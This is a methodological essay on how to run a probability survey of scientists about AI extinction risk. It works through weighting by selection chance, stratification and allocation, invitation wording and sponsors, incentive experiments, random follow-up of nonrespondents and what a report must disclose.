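Sampling papers instead of people gives prolific authors a much higher chance of selection. Suppose half of a country's scientists published one paper in the period and half published ten, all with teams of the same size. If 40% of the occasional authors and 20% of the prolific ones are concerned about AI risk, the true share is 30%. A random sample of 1,100 authorships will include about 1,000 from prolific authors and 100 from occasional ones. If everyone answers, about 240 of the 1,100, or 22%, will be concerned.

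Weighting each answer by one divided by the person's chance of selection corrects this. A prolific author here was ten times as likely to be selected as an occasional author, so each occasional author's answer should count ten times as much. The 200 concerned prolific authors then count as 200 and the 40 concerned occasional authors as 400. Together they make up 600 of a weighted total of 2,000, which is the correct 30%.

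Team size matters too. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) points out that sampling authorship records over-represents large teams. Its authors drew an article at random and then drew one of the people on it at random, and their weights took account of the chance at each step. If organisers draw a small fraction d of all papers in this way, a scientist's chance of selection is approximately

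chance = d × (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers of authors on each of her papers. With d at 1%, someone with ten papers by teams of five has a chance of about 2%. Someone with a single paper by a team of 20 has a chance of 0.05%, and an answer from her should count 40 times as much.

Weights this uneven are costly, because a few people's answers then dominate the result. Statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which a design increases the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For weights w and n respondents, a common approximation is

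design effect = n × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)²

In the example with 1,100 authorships it is about 3, so the 1,100 answers are only as precise as 364 from a simple random sample. Drawing people instead of papers avoids most of this loss of precision. The organisers would still need weights for duplicates, since a person with two profiles is about twice as likely to be drawn, but those weights vary much less.

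### Choosing the strata

A survey meant to compare disciplines has to stratify by discipline first. Eight disciplines might be enough: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, earth sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science, and social sciences. Most AI researchers would fall under mathematics and computer science, and organisers could mark them on the list to compare their answers with those in earlier surveys.

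Country or region, career stage and use of AI are worth including because each might be related to concern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, concern was related to region and, to a lesser extent, length of career.

Survey organisers can estimate scientists' AI use before inviting them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, wrote to authors of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists took part. The team measured each author's prior AI use as the share of their earlier publications that involved AI, which software identified from titles and abstracts. This measure misses AI use that titles and abstracts don't mention, such as a historian using a chatbot to edit her prose, so a survey should also ask respondents directly.

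Eight disciplines, four regions, three career stages and two levels of AI use make 192 combinations. Treating each one as a separate stratum and collecting 420 answers from each would require more than 80,000 answers, which would be far too expensive. Organisers can instead set a target only for each discipline. They sort the list of, say, 84,000 biologists by region, then career stage, then AI use, pick a random starting point and invite every 40th person. The 2,100 people they invite will match the list closely on region and reasonably well on career stage and AI use.

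This leaves few answers from small groups within a discipline. If a tenth of geologists use AI in their research, 420 answers from geologists will include about 42 from AI users, and a share of 30% among those users would have a margin of error of 14 points. It makes more sense to compare users with non-users across all eight disciplines together, unless the organisers invite extra users and give their answers less weight.

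### Scientists who work in several fields

A biochemist who trains neural networks could belong to biology, chemistry or computer science. Organisers should assign her to one stratum before the draw, using a rule such as the field of most of her recent papers, with ties broken at random. If they left her on two lists, with a 10% chance of selection from one and 4% from the other, her overall chance would be 13.6%, and her weight would have to be based on that figure.

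Respondents may classify themselves differently from the list they were drawn from. *Success in Science* (2026) describes a survey in which scientists in Poland were asked for their leading field. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman also asked people to choose a single area of expertise in their survey of earth scientists about climate change (Eos, 2009). Organisers can use such answers to report results by discipline if each person keeps the weight of the stratum she was drawn from. Suppose they invited one in 10 chemists and one in 50 biologists. A respondent from the chemistry list who calls herself a biologist should count as 10 people in the biology figure, because her chance of selection was one in 10.

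### How many people to invite

The usual formula for the number of answers needed to estimate a share p within a margin e, 19 times out of 20, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

For a share near 30% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives a sample size of 323. Organisers who cannot predict the share can set p at 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 385. CWTS's *sampling strategy and responses* took this approach in a survey of researchers by world region that drew on ORCID, a register in which researchers create their own records.

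The organisers would need 323 answers from a simple random sample, but they need 420 if the design effect is 1.3. Weights would produce a design effect that large if half the respondents counted about 3.4 times as much as the other half. The AAAS poll had a design effect of only 1.10, so 1.3 is a fairly cautious allowance.

The number of invitations then depends on the response rate.

| Response rate | Invitations per discipline | Invitations for eight disciplines |
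|---|---|---|
| 50% | 840 | 6,720 |
| 20% | 2,100 | 16,800 |
| 10% | 4,200 | 33,600 |
| 4% | 10,500 | 84,000 |

Several large surveys of academics have done about as badly as in the last row. One, *Attitudes, willingness, and resources to cover Article Publishing Charges (APC)* (2022), drew journals at random within broad disciplines and wrote to the corresponding authors of their papers. Another used a scientific honour society, Sigma Xi, and did somewhat better, according to the James G. Martin Center's *The Scientific Mind* (2025).

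| Survey | List | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecklund and colleagues | Biologists and physicists in eight regions | 22,525 | 9,422 | 41.8% |
| Eos | Directory of earth scientists | 10,257 | 3,146 | 30.7% |
| Rainie and Funk | AAAS members | 19,984 | 3,748 | 18.8% |
| *Success in Science* | Authors in Poland | 65,300 | 11,315 | 17.3% |
| James G. Martin Center | Sigma Xi | 1,432 | 169 | 11.8% |
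| Van Buskirk and colleagues | US faculty | 71,390 | 3,510 | About 5% |
| *Attitudes, willingness, and resources to cover Article Publishing Charges (APC)* | Corresponding authors | 82,603 | 3,422 | 4.1% |
| Myers and colleagues | US professors | 130,785 | 4,357 | 3.3% |

The Polish team reports a response rate of 20.97%, but that counts all 13,694 people who opened the questionnaire. Only 11,315 completed it, which is still impressive for a survey that took a median of 40 minutes. Mass e-mails can get much lower response rates than any in the table. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) estimates a rate of about 1.6%, and many recipients told the team that the message had gone to their junk folder.

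The number of invitations needed depends on the response rate, which varies by discipline and country. In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), the share of people who clicked on the survey link ranged from 12.9% in oncology to 34.1% in the history and philosophy of science. If everyone who clicked had finished the survey, getting 420 responses would take about 3,260 invitations in oncology and 1,230 in the history and philosophy of science. *The European research elite* (2025) reports response rates above 30% in Norway, Italy and Germany, and of 10% or less in Austria, Switzerland and Portugal. Organisers could first invite a small random batch from each stratum and use its response rate to decide how many more people to invite.

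A small discipline may have too few members to yield the number of responses needed. If it has 2,000 members, about 280 responses would be as precise as 323 from a very large discipline, before any design effect. But at a 10% response rate, inviting all 2,000 would produce only 200 responses.

Comparing disciplines also takes more answers than estimating a figure for each one. If two disciplines each have a margin of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7, so results of 30% and 36% would not be enough to conclude that the disciplines differ. To estimate the difference within 5 points, the organisers would need about 840 answers from each discipline. These numbers do not allow for nonresponse bias.

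### Dividing the sample between disciplines

The organisers can divide n answers between disciplines in three standard ways. In the formulas, H is the number of disciplines, N the number of scientists in the country, and N_h the number in discipline h.

- Equal allocation: n_h = n / H
- Proportional allocation: n_h = n × N_h / N
- Neyman allocation: n_h = n × N_h × S_h / (the sum of N × S over all disciplines)

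S_h is the standard deviation of the answers in discipline h. For a yes-or-no question to which a share p of people answer yes, it is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when opinion is evenly split. Neyman allocation takes more answers from disciplines that are large or divided, and it gives the most precise estimate for all scientists together.

Suppose a country has 80,000 biologists, of whom 10% are concerned, and 20,000 computer scientists, of whom 50% are. The true share for both together is 18%. S is 0.3 for biologists and 0.5 for computer scientists. With 840 answers and no further design effect, the three methods give these margins of error:

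| Allocation | Biologists | Computer scientists | Margin for biologists | Margin for computer scientists | Margin for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 420 | 420 | 2.9 points | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Proportional | 672 | 168 | 2.3 points | 7.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Neyman | 593 | 247 | 2.4 points | 6.2 points | 2.3 points |

Equal allocation is the best choice here for comparing the disciplines. It gives a much more precise estimate for computer scientists than proportional allocation does, while the estimate for all scientists is only slightly less precise. Neyman allocation is also harder to use in practice, because the organisers would have to know roughly how divided each discipline is before surveying it. An allocation that is ideal for the extinction question may be poor for another question.

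Equal allocation loses more precision in the estimate for all scientists when one discipline is much larger than the others. Suppose 65% of all scientists are in medicine and 5% are in each of seven other disciplines, and 30% of people in each discipline are concerned. With 420 answers from each discipline, the margin of error for all scientists would be 2.9 points. If the organisers allocated the same 3,360 answers proportionally, the margin would be 1.5 points, but each of the seven smaller disciplines would have only 168 answers. A compromise is to collect at least 420 answers from every discipline and any extra ones from the largest.

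Government statisticians also use unequal sampling rates. The *2023 Survey of Doctorate Recipients New Cohort Sample Allocation And Selection Table* divides new graduates by doctoral field, sex and minority status and sets a sampling rate for each group.

### Recovering a figure for all scientists

Sampling equal numbers from each discipline makes the unweighted total misleading. In the two-discipline example, 42 of the 420 biologists and 210 of the 420 computer scientists would be concerned. That is 252 of 840, or 30%, when the true share is 18%. The correction is to count each biologist as 80,000 / 420 people, or about 190, and each computer scientist as 20,000 / 420, or about 48. The 42 concerned biologists then represent 8,000 people and the 210 concerned computer scientists represent 10,000, which together is 18% of the country's 100,000 scientists.

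The calculation requires an accurate count of the scientists in each discipline. If duplicate profiles inflated the number of computer scientists from 20,000 to 25,000, the weighted figure would be 19.5% instead of 18%. Organisers could estimate the duplication rate from the names they check by hand and reduce each discipline's total to match.

Dividing by the number of people who answered also corrects for different response rates between disciplines, but not for differences within a discipline, such as biologists worried about AI risk replying more often than other biologists.

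### What earlier surveys of scientists achieved

Doran and Zimmerman showed that researchers can use a directory to survey a whole discipline. Their directory listed all geoscience faculty at the academic institutions that reported to it, as well as researchers at state geological surveys and US federal facilities. Their questionnaire took under two minutes, which may help explain why 30.7% of the people they invited took part. An extinction question and a few questions about the respondent would also fit within two minutes.

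Overall, 82% of their respondents agreed that human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climate scientists who published mainly on climate change, the figure was 97%, but it came from only 77 people. Agreement was 64% among the 36 meteorologists who answered, with a margin of sampling error of about 16 points, and 47% among 103 economic geologists.

Sampling each specialty separately might not have solved this, because Doran and Zimmerman seem to have invited everyone in the directory. If so, there were no more meteorologists to invite, and only a longer list or a higher response rate could have helped. Their 82% also depends on how many people from each specialty replied, and 90% of respondents worked in the United States.

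Ecklund and colleagues listed 61,020 biologists and physicists in eight regions and surveyed 22,525 of them about religion. Although the subject is personal, 42% responded. The results were also weighted. The response rate is the best evidence that scientists with no professional connection to a subject will answer questions about it in large numbers.

These surveys covered only two disciplines, and some regional groups were small. Hong Kong had 326 respondents, about half of them physicists, so an estimate of 30% among its physicists would have a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. The surveys ran from 2013 in the United Kingdom to 2015 in the United States. Belief in God probably changes little in two years, but opinions about AI could change a lot, so a survey about extinction should reach every country in the same few weeks.

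The SciOPS panel could work at that speed. Eric Welch and his colleagues at Arizona State University founded it to change how scientists communicate with the public and the media, according to ASU News' *SciOPS gives us a look into scientists' minds* (2021). According to SciOPS, the standing panel has thousands of researchers in universities, industry and government, and most of the surveys they receive should take less than ten minutes. Members must have a PhD in science or engineering and still work in the field. CSTEPS, the university centre that runs the panel, has used it to ask about changes in US science policy since January 2025, and 85% of respondents called the changes "very negative".

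The same centre, CSTEPS, surveyed academic scientists on AI and reports that 88% of respondents preferred academic-led regulation of AI to leaving oversight solely to government agencies.

Scientists can join the SciOPS panel by filling in a form on its website, so it is at least partly an opt-in sample. The panel's general description gives no sampling frame or response rate. The panel could supply a probability sample only if the organisers recruited members by random draw from a known list and analysed them separately from the volunteers. They could also send both groups the extinction question, to see whether scientists who volunteer for surveys are more worried than those drawn at random.

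## How should such a survey deal with people who do not answer?

A random draw gives every scientist on the list a known chance of being invited, but those invited may not reply. In most of the surveys of academics in the previous section, more than 80% did not. Weighting the answers afterwards is easy but works badly when people's opinions affect whether they reply. Organisers can learn much more by deciding in advance how to word the invitation, whom to pay and which nonrespondents to follow up with.

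### What should the invitation reveal?

An invitation could state the specific subject, for example "a survey about whether AI could cause human extinction". It could instead give a true but general description, as AI Impacts did with "the future of AI progress". Or the survey could mix a few questions about AI with questions on topics such as research funding, peer review, pandemics and climate change, and the invitation could call it a survey about science and society.

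Describing a survey's topic explicitly can distort the sample. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment on contributors to the World Wildlife Fund. Some received a postal questionnaire that was presented as a survey about birds and bird-watching, and others received one presented as a survey about the design of indoor shopping malls. Those who answered the bird version were much more likely to say that they had watched birds in the past year. The difference was smaller when the envelope contained $2, presumably because the money persuaded people who did not care about birds to respond.

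Tourangeau's team found little sign in an experiment that a survey's sponsor affects who replies. It invited 3,000 members of two opt-in panels, who had already answered questions about guns, to a second survey that seemed unrelated. The invitation named one of three fictitious sponsors at random: a gun owners' group, a group for victims of gun violence or a neutral research centre. Response rates were between 66% and 68% for all three, and respondents' answers to the first survey were mostly similar to nonrespondents'. But panel members take surveys habitually, and scientists may pay more attention to who is asking.

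The sponsor did affect some of the answers. When the request came from the gun owners' group, respondents favoured gun control less than they had in the first survey. An AI safety organisation might similarly get higher estimates of extinction risk than a university would, even from the same scientists.

A neutral sponsor reduces bias but may not remove it. *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* describes a postal survey in which the researchers already knew which recipients supported the March of Dimes, an American health charity. Letters that named the University of Michigan as sponsor got more replies than letters that named the charity, and the answers were less biased. Supporters of the charity were over-represented among those who replied to either letter, perhaps because people who support charities are also more willing to help researchers.

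For AI researchers, a general description from a university is probably enough. For other scientists, the questionnaire on many topics is better, because even describing the topic as "the future of AI" would attract chemists and geologists with strong feelings about AI. The broader questionnaire would also show whether they worry more about AI than about pandemics or climate change. But the extra topics take time, and in the gun experiment 69.9% of people completed the survey when the invitation gave its length as five minutes, compared with 65.4% when it gave 20 minutes.

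### Is a vague invitation honest?

People cannot properly consent to a survey if the organisers hide something that would have changed their minds. The refusals by Hubert Dreyfus and Thomas Dietterich show that some scientists would not want to help produce a figure about extinction. But if the invitation lets such people drop out before anyone counts them, the published figure will misrepresent the rest of their profession, including colleagues who share their opinion.

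A general description is defensible if it is true and people learn the specific subject before they have to answer. "The future of AI progress" accurately described most of the 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues had approval from the University of Bonn's ethics committee. Organisers of a new survey could go further by warning people just before the extinction question, letting them skip it, and offering a button at the end that deletes all their answers. The number of people who skip the question or delete their answers would show how many objected once they knew the subject.

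Hiding the sponsor is harder to justify. A scientist may be happy to answer a question about extinction but unwilling to do so for a particular organisation. The first page should name everyone who runs or funds the survey, even if the e-mail mentions only the university. Fictitious sponsors like those in the gun experiment would be a mistake, because scientists who discovered the deception might never answer another survey on the subject.

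### Testing the invitation

Organisers can measure how much the wording of the invitation matters by sending each version to a random part of the sample and comparing the answers as well as the response rates. If the survey sends 16,800 invitations, split evenly between two versions, and 20% of people reply, each version would get about 1,680 answers. If about 30% of respondents are concerned, the difference between the versions would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points.

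Survey organisers can test several features of the invitation at once with a factorial design, which assigns each combination of features to a random group. *The Effect of Invitation Design on Web Survey Response Rates* reports such an experiment on 15,652 people, which varied five features, including the subject line, the length of the text and the estimated time to complete the survey. A survey about AI could vary the description and the sponsor. If a university and an AI safety organisation were really running the survey together, half of the e-mails could come from each.

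If answers differ, the invitation may have attracted different people or changed what the same people said. To separate these effects, the organisers could send some people the neutral invitation, then show an explicit description on the first page to a random half of those who open the survey. If hardly anyone leaves at that point, any difference between the halves must come from the description changing people's answers.

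If different versions of the invitation produce the same answers, the organisers can conclude that the wording made little difference, but the sample may still be biased. In the March of Dimes survey, for example, supporters were over-represented whichever sponsor the letter named.

### Fewer invitations and larger payments

Under AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 results, lilly, the commenter who had criticised the 15% response rate, suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each, instead of inviting everyone and paying $50.

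Another commenter objected that 4,000 payments of $100 would cost $400,000, compared with roughly $139,000 for 2,778 payments of $50. But organisers pay only the people who answer, and Lilly pointed out that even if the response rate doubled to 30%, the 1,200 payments would total $120,000. With 1,200 answers, the margin of error around a figure of 40% would be about 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 points for 2,778 answers. That loss of precision is small if the higher response rate removes several points of bias.

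Katja Grace replied that she had tried offering $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace gave no figures in the discussion. Her other trials that year used small batches and changed several parts of the e-mail at once. If she tested the payment the same way, chance or another change could explain the result. A stranger's offer of $100 might also look like a scam.

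Evidence from academics suggests that payments help, but only modestly. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and colleagues randomly assigned the US professors in their survey to different payments and reminders. Some professors were offered nothing, while others could enter a lottery for a gift card, vote for a charity to receive a donation, or do both. Each professor also received zero, one or two reminders. The completion rate was about 1.9% with no payment and no reminder, and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. Reminders made much more difference than payments did, although a small chance of a gift card is a weaker incentive than a guaranteed $50.

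Paying in advance can work better than promising to pay later. Among US oncologists, 41% took part in a survey when a $50 cheque came with the request, compared with 29% when the cheque was promised for afterwards. Paying in advance would be expensive in a large survey of scientists, because most of the people who received the money would probably not answer. It makes more sense for a small group that the organisers particularly want to reach.

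### What different payments can reveal

A weakness of the proposal to pay everyone $100 is that nobody could tell how the payment changed the result. Paul Christiano agreed with lilly that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias, but this would require a comparison group that is offered less.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a comparison works. In April 2020, Statistics Norway, the national statistics agency, drew 10,000 adults at random for a survey about the country's first COVID-19 lockdown and invited most of them to answer online. The online invitations offered randomly chosen groups different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The participation rate was 45.7% among people offered no chance of a card and 51.6% among those offered a 7% or 10% chance.

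Because the groups were random, they should have contained the same proportion of people who had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown. But 7.5% of respondents in the unpaid group said they had applied, compared with 10.4% in the group with the best chance of a card. So in at least one group, the people who answered can't have been typical of the whole group.

People who answered only because of the best offer were more than four times as likely to have applied for benefits as people who would have answered for nothing. Of every 1,000 people invited without payment, 457 answered, and about 34 of them had applied. Of every 1,000 given the best offer, 516 answered, and about 54 had applied. The offer therefore brought in 59 more people, of whom about 20, or a third, had applied. Using unrounded figures, Dutz and colleagues put this share at 31.9%.

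In general, if a low payment gets a response rate r₀ and a share s₀ of those respondents are concerned, and a high payment gets r₁ and s₁, then

share concerned among the extra respondents = (r₁s₁ − r₀s₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose a survey offers $25 to 4,000 scientists and $100 to another 4,000. With $25, 15% answer and 40% of them are concerned. With $100, 25% answer and 34% of them are concerned. The extra respondents that the larger payment brings in are 10% of those invited, and (0.25 × 34% − 0.15 × 40%) / 0.10, or 25%, of them are concerned. This would be good evidence that reluctant scientists are less concerned, although the 25% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The payments would total $115,000, less than AI Impacts' payments in 2023 would have cost.

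The calculation assumes that a larger payment does not change anyone's answer or deter people who would have accepted a smaller one. If Grace is right that $100 lowered the response rate, the second assumption may be false for AI researchers. The calculation also does not cover the 75% of scientists who would refuse even $100.

Larger payments can increase bias even as they raise the response rate. Dutz and colleagues could check their survey against government records for everyone invited. People who answered without payment had earned 18% more before the lockdown than the population as a whole, while respondents offered the most had earned 30% more. Organisers should therefore vary the payments to find out about bias, rather than assume that the highest payment gives the most accurate result.

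*Money, Time, and Grant Design* used its random payments and reminders similarly. The analysis estimated each professor's chance of answering and tested whether those less likely to answer gave different responses. It found no significant sign of this in five questions about how professors would use a grant. That is mildly reassuring about surveys of academics, but opinions about grants probably affect who answers less than opinions about AI catastrophe do. More than 95% of professors did not answer even with the most generous offer.

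### Pursuing a random sample of nonrespondents

The most direct way to find out what nonrespondents think is to choose some of them at random and try much harder to reach them. Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted excerpt from their 1946 article, recommend this to reduce nonresponse bias. In their design, organisers first send a cheap postal questionnaire to everyone in the sample. They then interview a random subset of those who did not reply and use the interviews to represent all of them.

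Suppose the organisers e-mail 1,000 scientists. In the first round, 200 (20%) answer, and 80 of those (40%) are concerned. The organisers then pick 200 of the 800 nonrespondents at random and pursue them by telephone, by post and with a larger payment. Of these, 120 (60%) answer, and 30 of those (25%) are concerned.

The first-round respondents represent only themselves, a fifth of the sample. The 120 people from the second round represent all 800 nonrespondents. The combined estimate is

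0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 25% = 8% + 20% = 28%

Simply adding the two groups together would give 110 concerned people out of 320, or 34%. That is too high because it gives too little weight to the people who did not answer the first e-mail.

The 28% still assumes that the 80 people who ignored the second round are like the 120 who answered it. The worst-case bounds drop that assumption. After the first round alone, the true share could be anything from 8%, if none of the 800 nonrespondents were concerned, to 88%, if all of them were. After the second round, the organisers know that at least 30 of the 200 people they pursued are concerned, which is 15%. At most 110 are, if all 80 who stayed silent are concerned, which is 55%. Applying these limits to all 800 nonrespondents gives

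lowest share = 8% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%

highest share = 8% + 0.8 × 55% = 52%

The gap between the bounds shrinks from 80 points to 32. These bounds leave out sampling error, which would be large with only 200 people in the second round. The follow-up also lets us estimate the selection ratio, which Christiano had to guess. If 28% of all the scientists are concerned, then 29% of the concerned scientists and 17% of the others answered the first e-mail, a ratio of 1.7.

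The second round needs answers from most of the people it pursues. If only 20% of them answered, the bounds would be 12% and 76%, which is not much better than before. The response can be even lower, as in Müller and Bostrom's follow-up, where only three of 28 people answered. Organisers could raise the response rate by asking for two minutes instead of 15, paying in advance, and having a senior person in the same discipline make the request. They should keep the same wording for the extinction question, and ideally the same mode, since someone may give a different number to an interviewer than on a web page.

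Survey researchers must also choose at random which nonrespondents to pursue. If they pursue whoever seems easiest to reach, the second round will have its own selection bias. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel point out in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* that small businesses in the survey they studied in effect opted in to answering, and that a random subsample of nonrespondents may limit this problem.

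Large official surveys use the method routinely. The American Community Survey first contacts households by post and telephone, then selects a subsample of those that have not responded, according to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The method has also been used with academics. IES's *National Study of Postsecondary Faculty* describes a US government survey in 1998–99 that sent questionnaires to about 28,600 faculty and instructional staff and drew a subsample of 19,813 for further follow-up. About 18,000 people completed the survey, and the weighted response rate was 83%. A private team could not expect to do as well today, but many faculty members will evidently answer if an organiser tries hard enough.

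Following up costs money, so the organisers have to decide how many people to pursue. If they pursue one nonrespondent in every k, the cheapest design for a given sampling error has approximately

k = √(c₂w / (c₀ + c₁w))

Here w is the share of people who answer the first round, c₀ is the cost of inviting one person, c₁ is the extra cost of each first-round answer, and c₂ is the cost of pursuing one person. The formula assumes that everyone pursued eventually answers and that opinions vary as much among nonrespondents as among respondents. If 20% answer the first round and the three costs are $3, $20 and $150, k is about 2, so the organisers should pursue about half the nonrespondents.

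At those prices, a survey with a margin of sampling error of 5 percentage points in each of eight disciplines would need about 4,600 invitations and 1,800 follow-ups and cost about $300,000, before allowing for any further design effect. Sending 16,800 invitations with no follow-ups would cost about $118,000. The cheaper survey would have a similar margin of sampling error, but its organisers would know nothing about the opinions of the 80% who did not answer.

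### What weighting can and cannot correct

Weighting corrects for differences in response rates between groups. For example, professors of medicine and health replied to Myers and colleagues less often than professors in other fields. Organisers can weight by discipline, seniority, citations and any other trait they know for everyone on the list.

Suppose researchers invite 1,000 senior and 1,000 junior scientists. Of the senior scientists, 100 answer, and 25 of them are concerned. Of the junior scientists, 200 answer, and 80 of them are concerned. The unweighted share is 105 out of 300, or 35%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 32.5%.

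The weighted estimate is correct only if, among both senior and junior scientists, those who answered are like those who did not. Suppose instead that concerned scientists in both groups were twice as likely to answer as the rest. The true share of concerned scientists would then be about 14% among senior scientists and 25% among junior ones, or just under 20% overall. Weighting would have lowered the estimate from 35% to 32.5%, which is still almost 13 points too high.

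Weighting can also make a result worse. In the Norwegian survey, the share of people who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points too high among respondents given the best offer. After Dutz and colleagues weighted these answers by age, gender, schooling and immigration status, the error rose to 4.6 points. They tried many other adjustments, including machine learning, but substantial bias remained. Organisers should publish results with and without weighting on such traits, and should not treat a small difference between the two as evidence that the bias is small.

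### Do late respondents resemble nonrespondents?

Organisers can compare people who answer the first e-mail with those who answer only after reminders. If the late respondents are less concerned about AI risk, the people who never answer may be even less concerned. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) formalises this idea in a method that needs data only from respondents.

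Suppose 10% of scientists answer at once and 44% of them are concerned, while another 10% answer after a reminder and 36% of them are concerned. If the share falls by another 8 points among the remaining 80%, then 28% of that group and about 30% of all the scientists are concerned. Without this correction, the published figure would be 40%.

Using late respondents to estimate the views of people who never answer assumes that the trend from early to late answers continues, which may be wrong. Late respondents may just have been on holiday. Dutz and colleagues distinguish people who never saw the invitation from people who saw it and declined, and they found evidence that the two groups differed from respondents in opposite directions. A reminder mainly reaches the first group, while a larger payment may persuade some of the second. A scientist who deleted the e-mail because she thinks talk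 of extinction is absurd will probably delete the reminder too, so late answers provide little evidence about people like her.

News can also make late respondents differ from early ones. If a widely reported AI accident happened between the first e-mail and the last reminder, late respondents might be more worried for that reason alone. The comparison needs no extra data, so organisers should publish it, but it cannot replace a random follow-up.

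### What the report must disclose

Readers can judge these methods only if the organisers describe them. Dutz and colleagues reviewed recent papers in leading economics journals that used surveys, and found that nearly half did not discuss nonresponse bias at all. A report on scientists' views of AI risk should include at least the following:

- The sampling frame, with its source and dates, the rules for including people, and the number for whom the organisers found no working address.
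- The full text of every invitation and reminder, with the dates, the payments offered and the number of people who received each version.
- The response rate under a named AAPOR definition. If everyone invited was eligible, the Polish survey in *Success in Science* had a rate of 17.3% under Response Rate 1, which counts only complete questionnaires, and 17.7% under Response Rate 2, which also counts partial ones. Neither is the 20.97% that the team reported.
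- Everyone who ran, sponsored or funded the survey, and which of those names people saw before they decided whether to take part.
- The number of people who saw each question and the number who answered it, so that readers can tell random assignment from skipping.
- Results for each discipline, with the number invited, the number who answered and the margin of error, as well as the weights used to combine them.
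- A sensitivity table that shows how the main result changes under different assumptions about the people who did not answer.

The sensitivity table for the example with 1,000 scientists could look like this. The assumptions in the last column apply to people who did not answer the follow-up.

| Assumption | Share concerned, first round only | Share concerned, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None of the missing people are concerned | 8% | 20% |
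| Concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to answer | 31% | 23% |
| Both groups were equally likely to answer | 40% | 28% |
| Unconcerned people were 1.5 times as likely to answer | 50% | 35% |
| All of the missing people are concerned | 88% | 52% |
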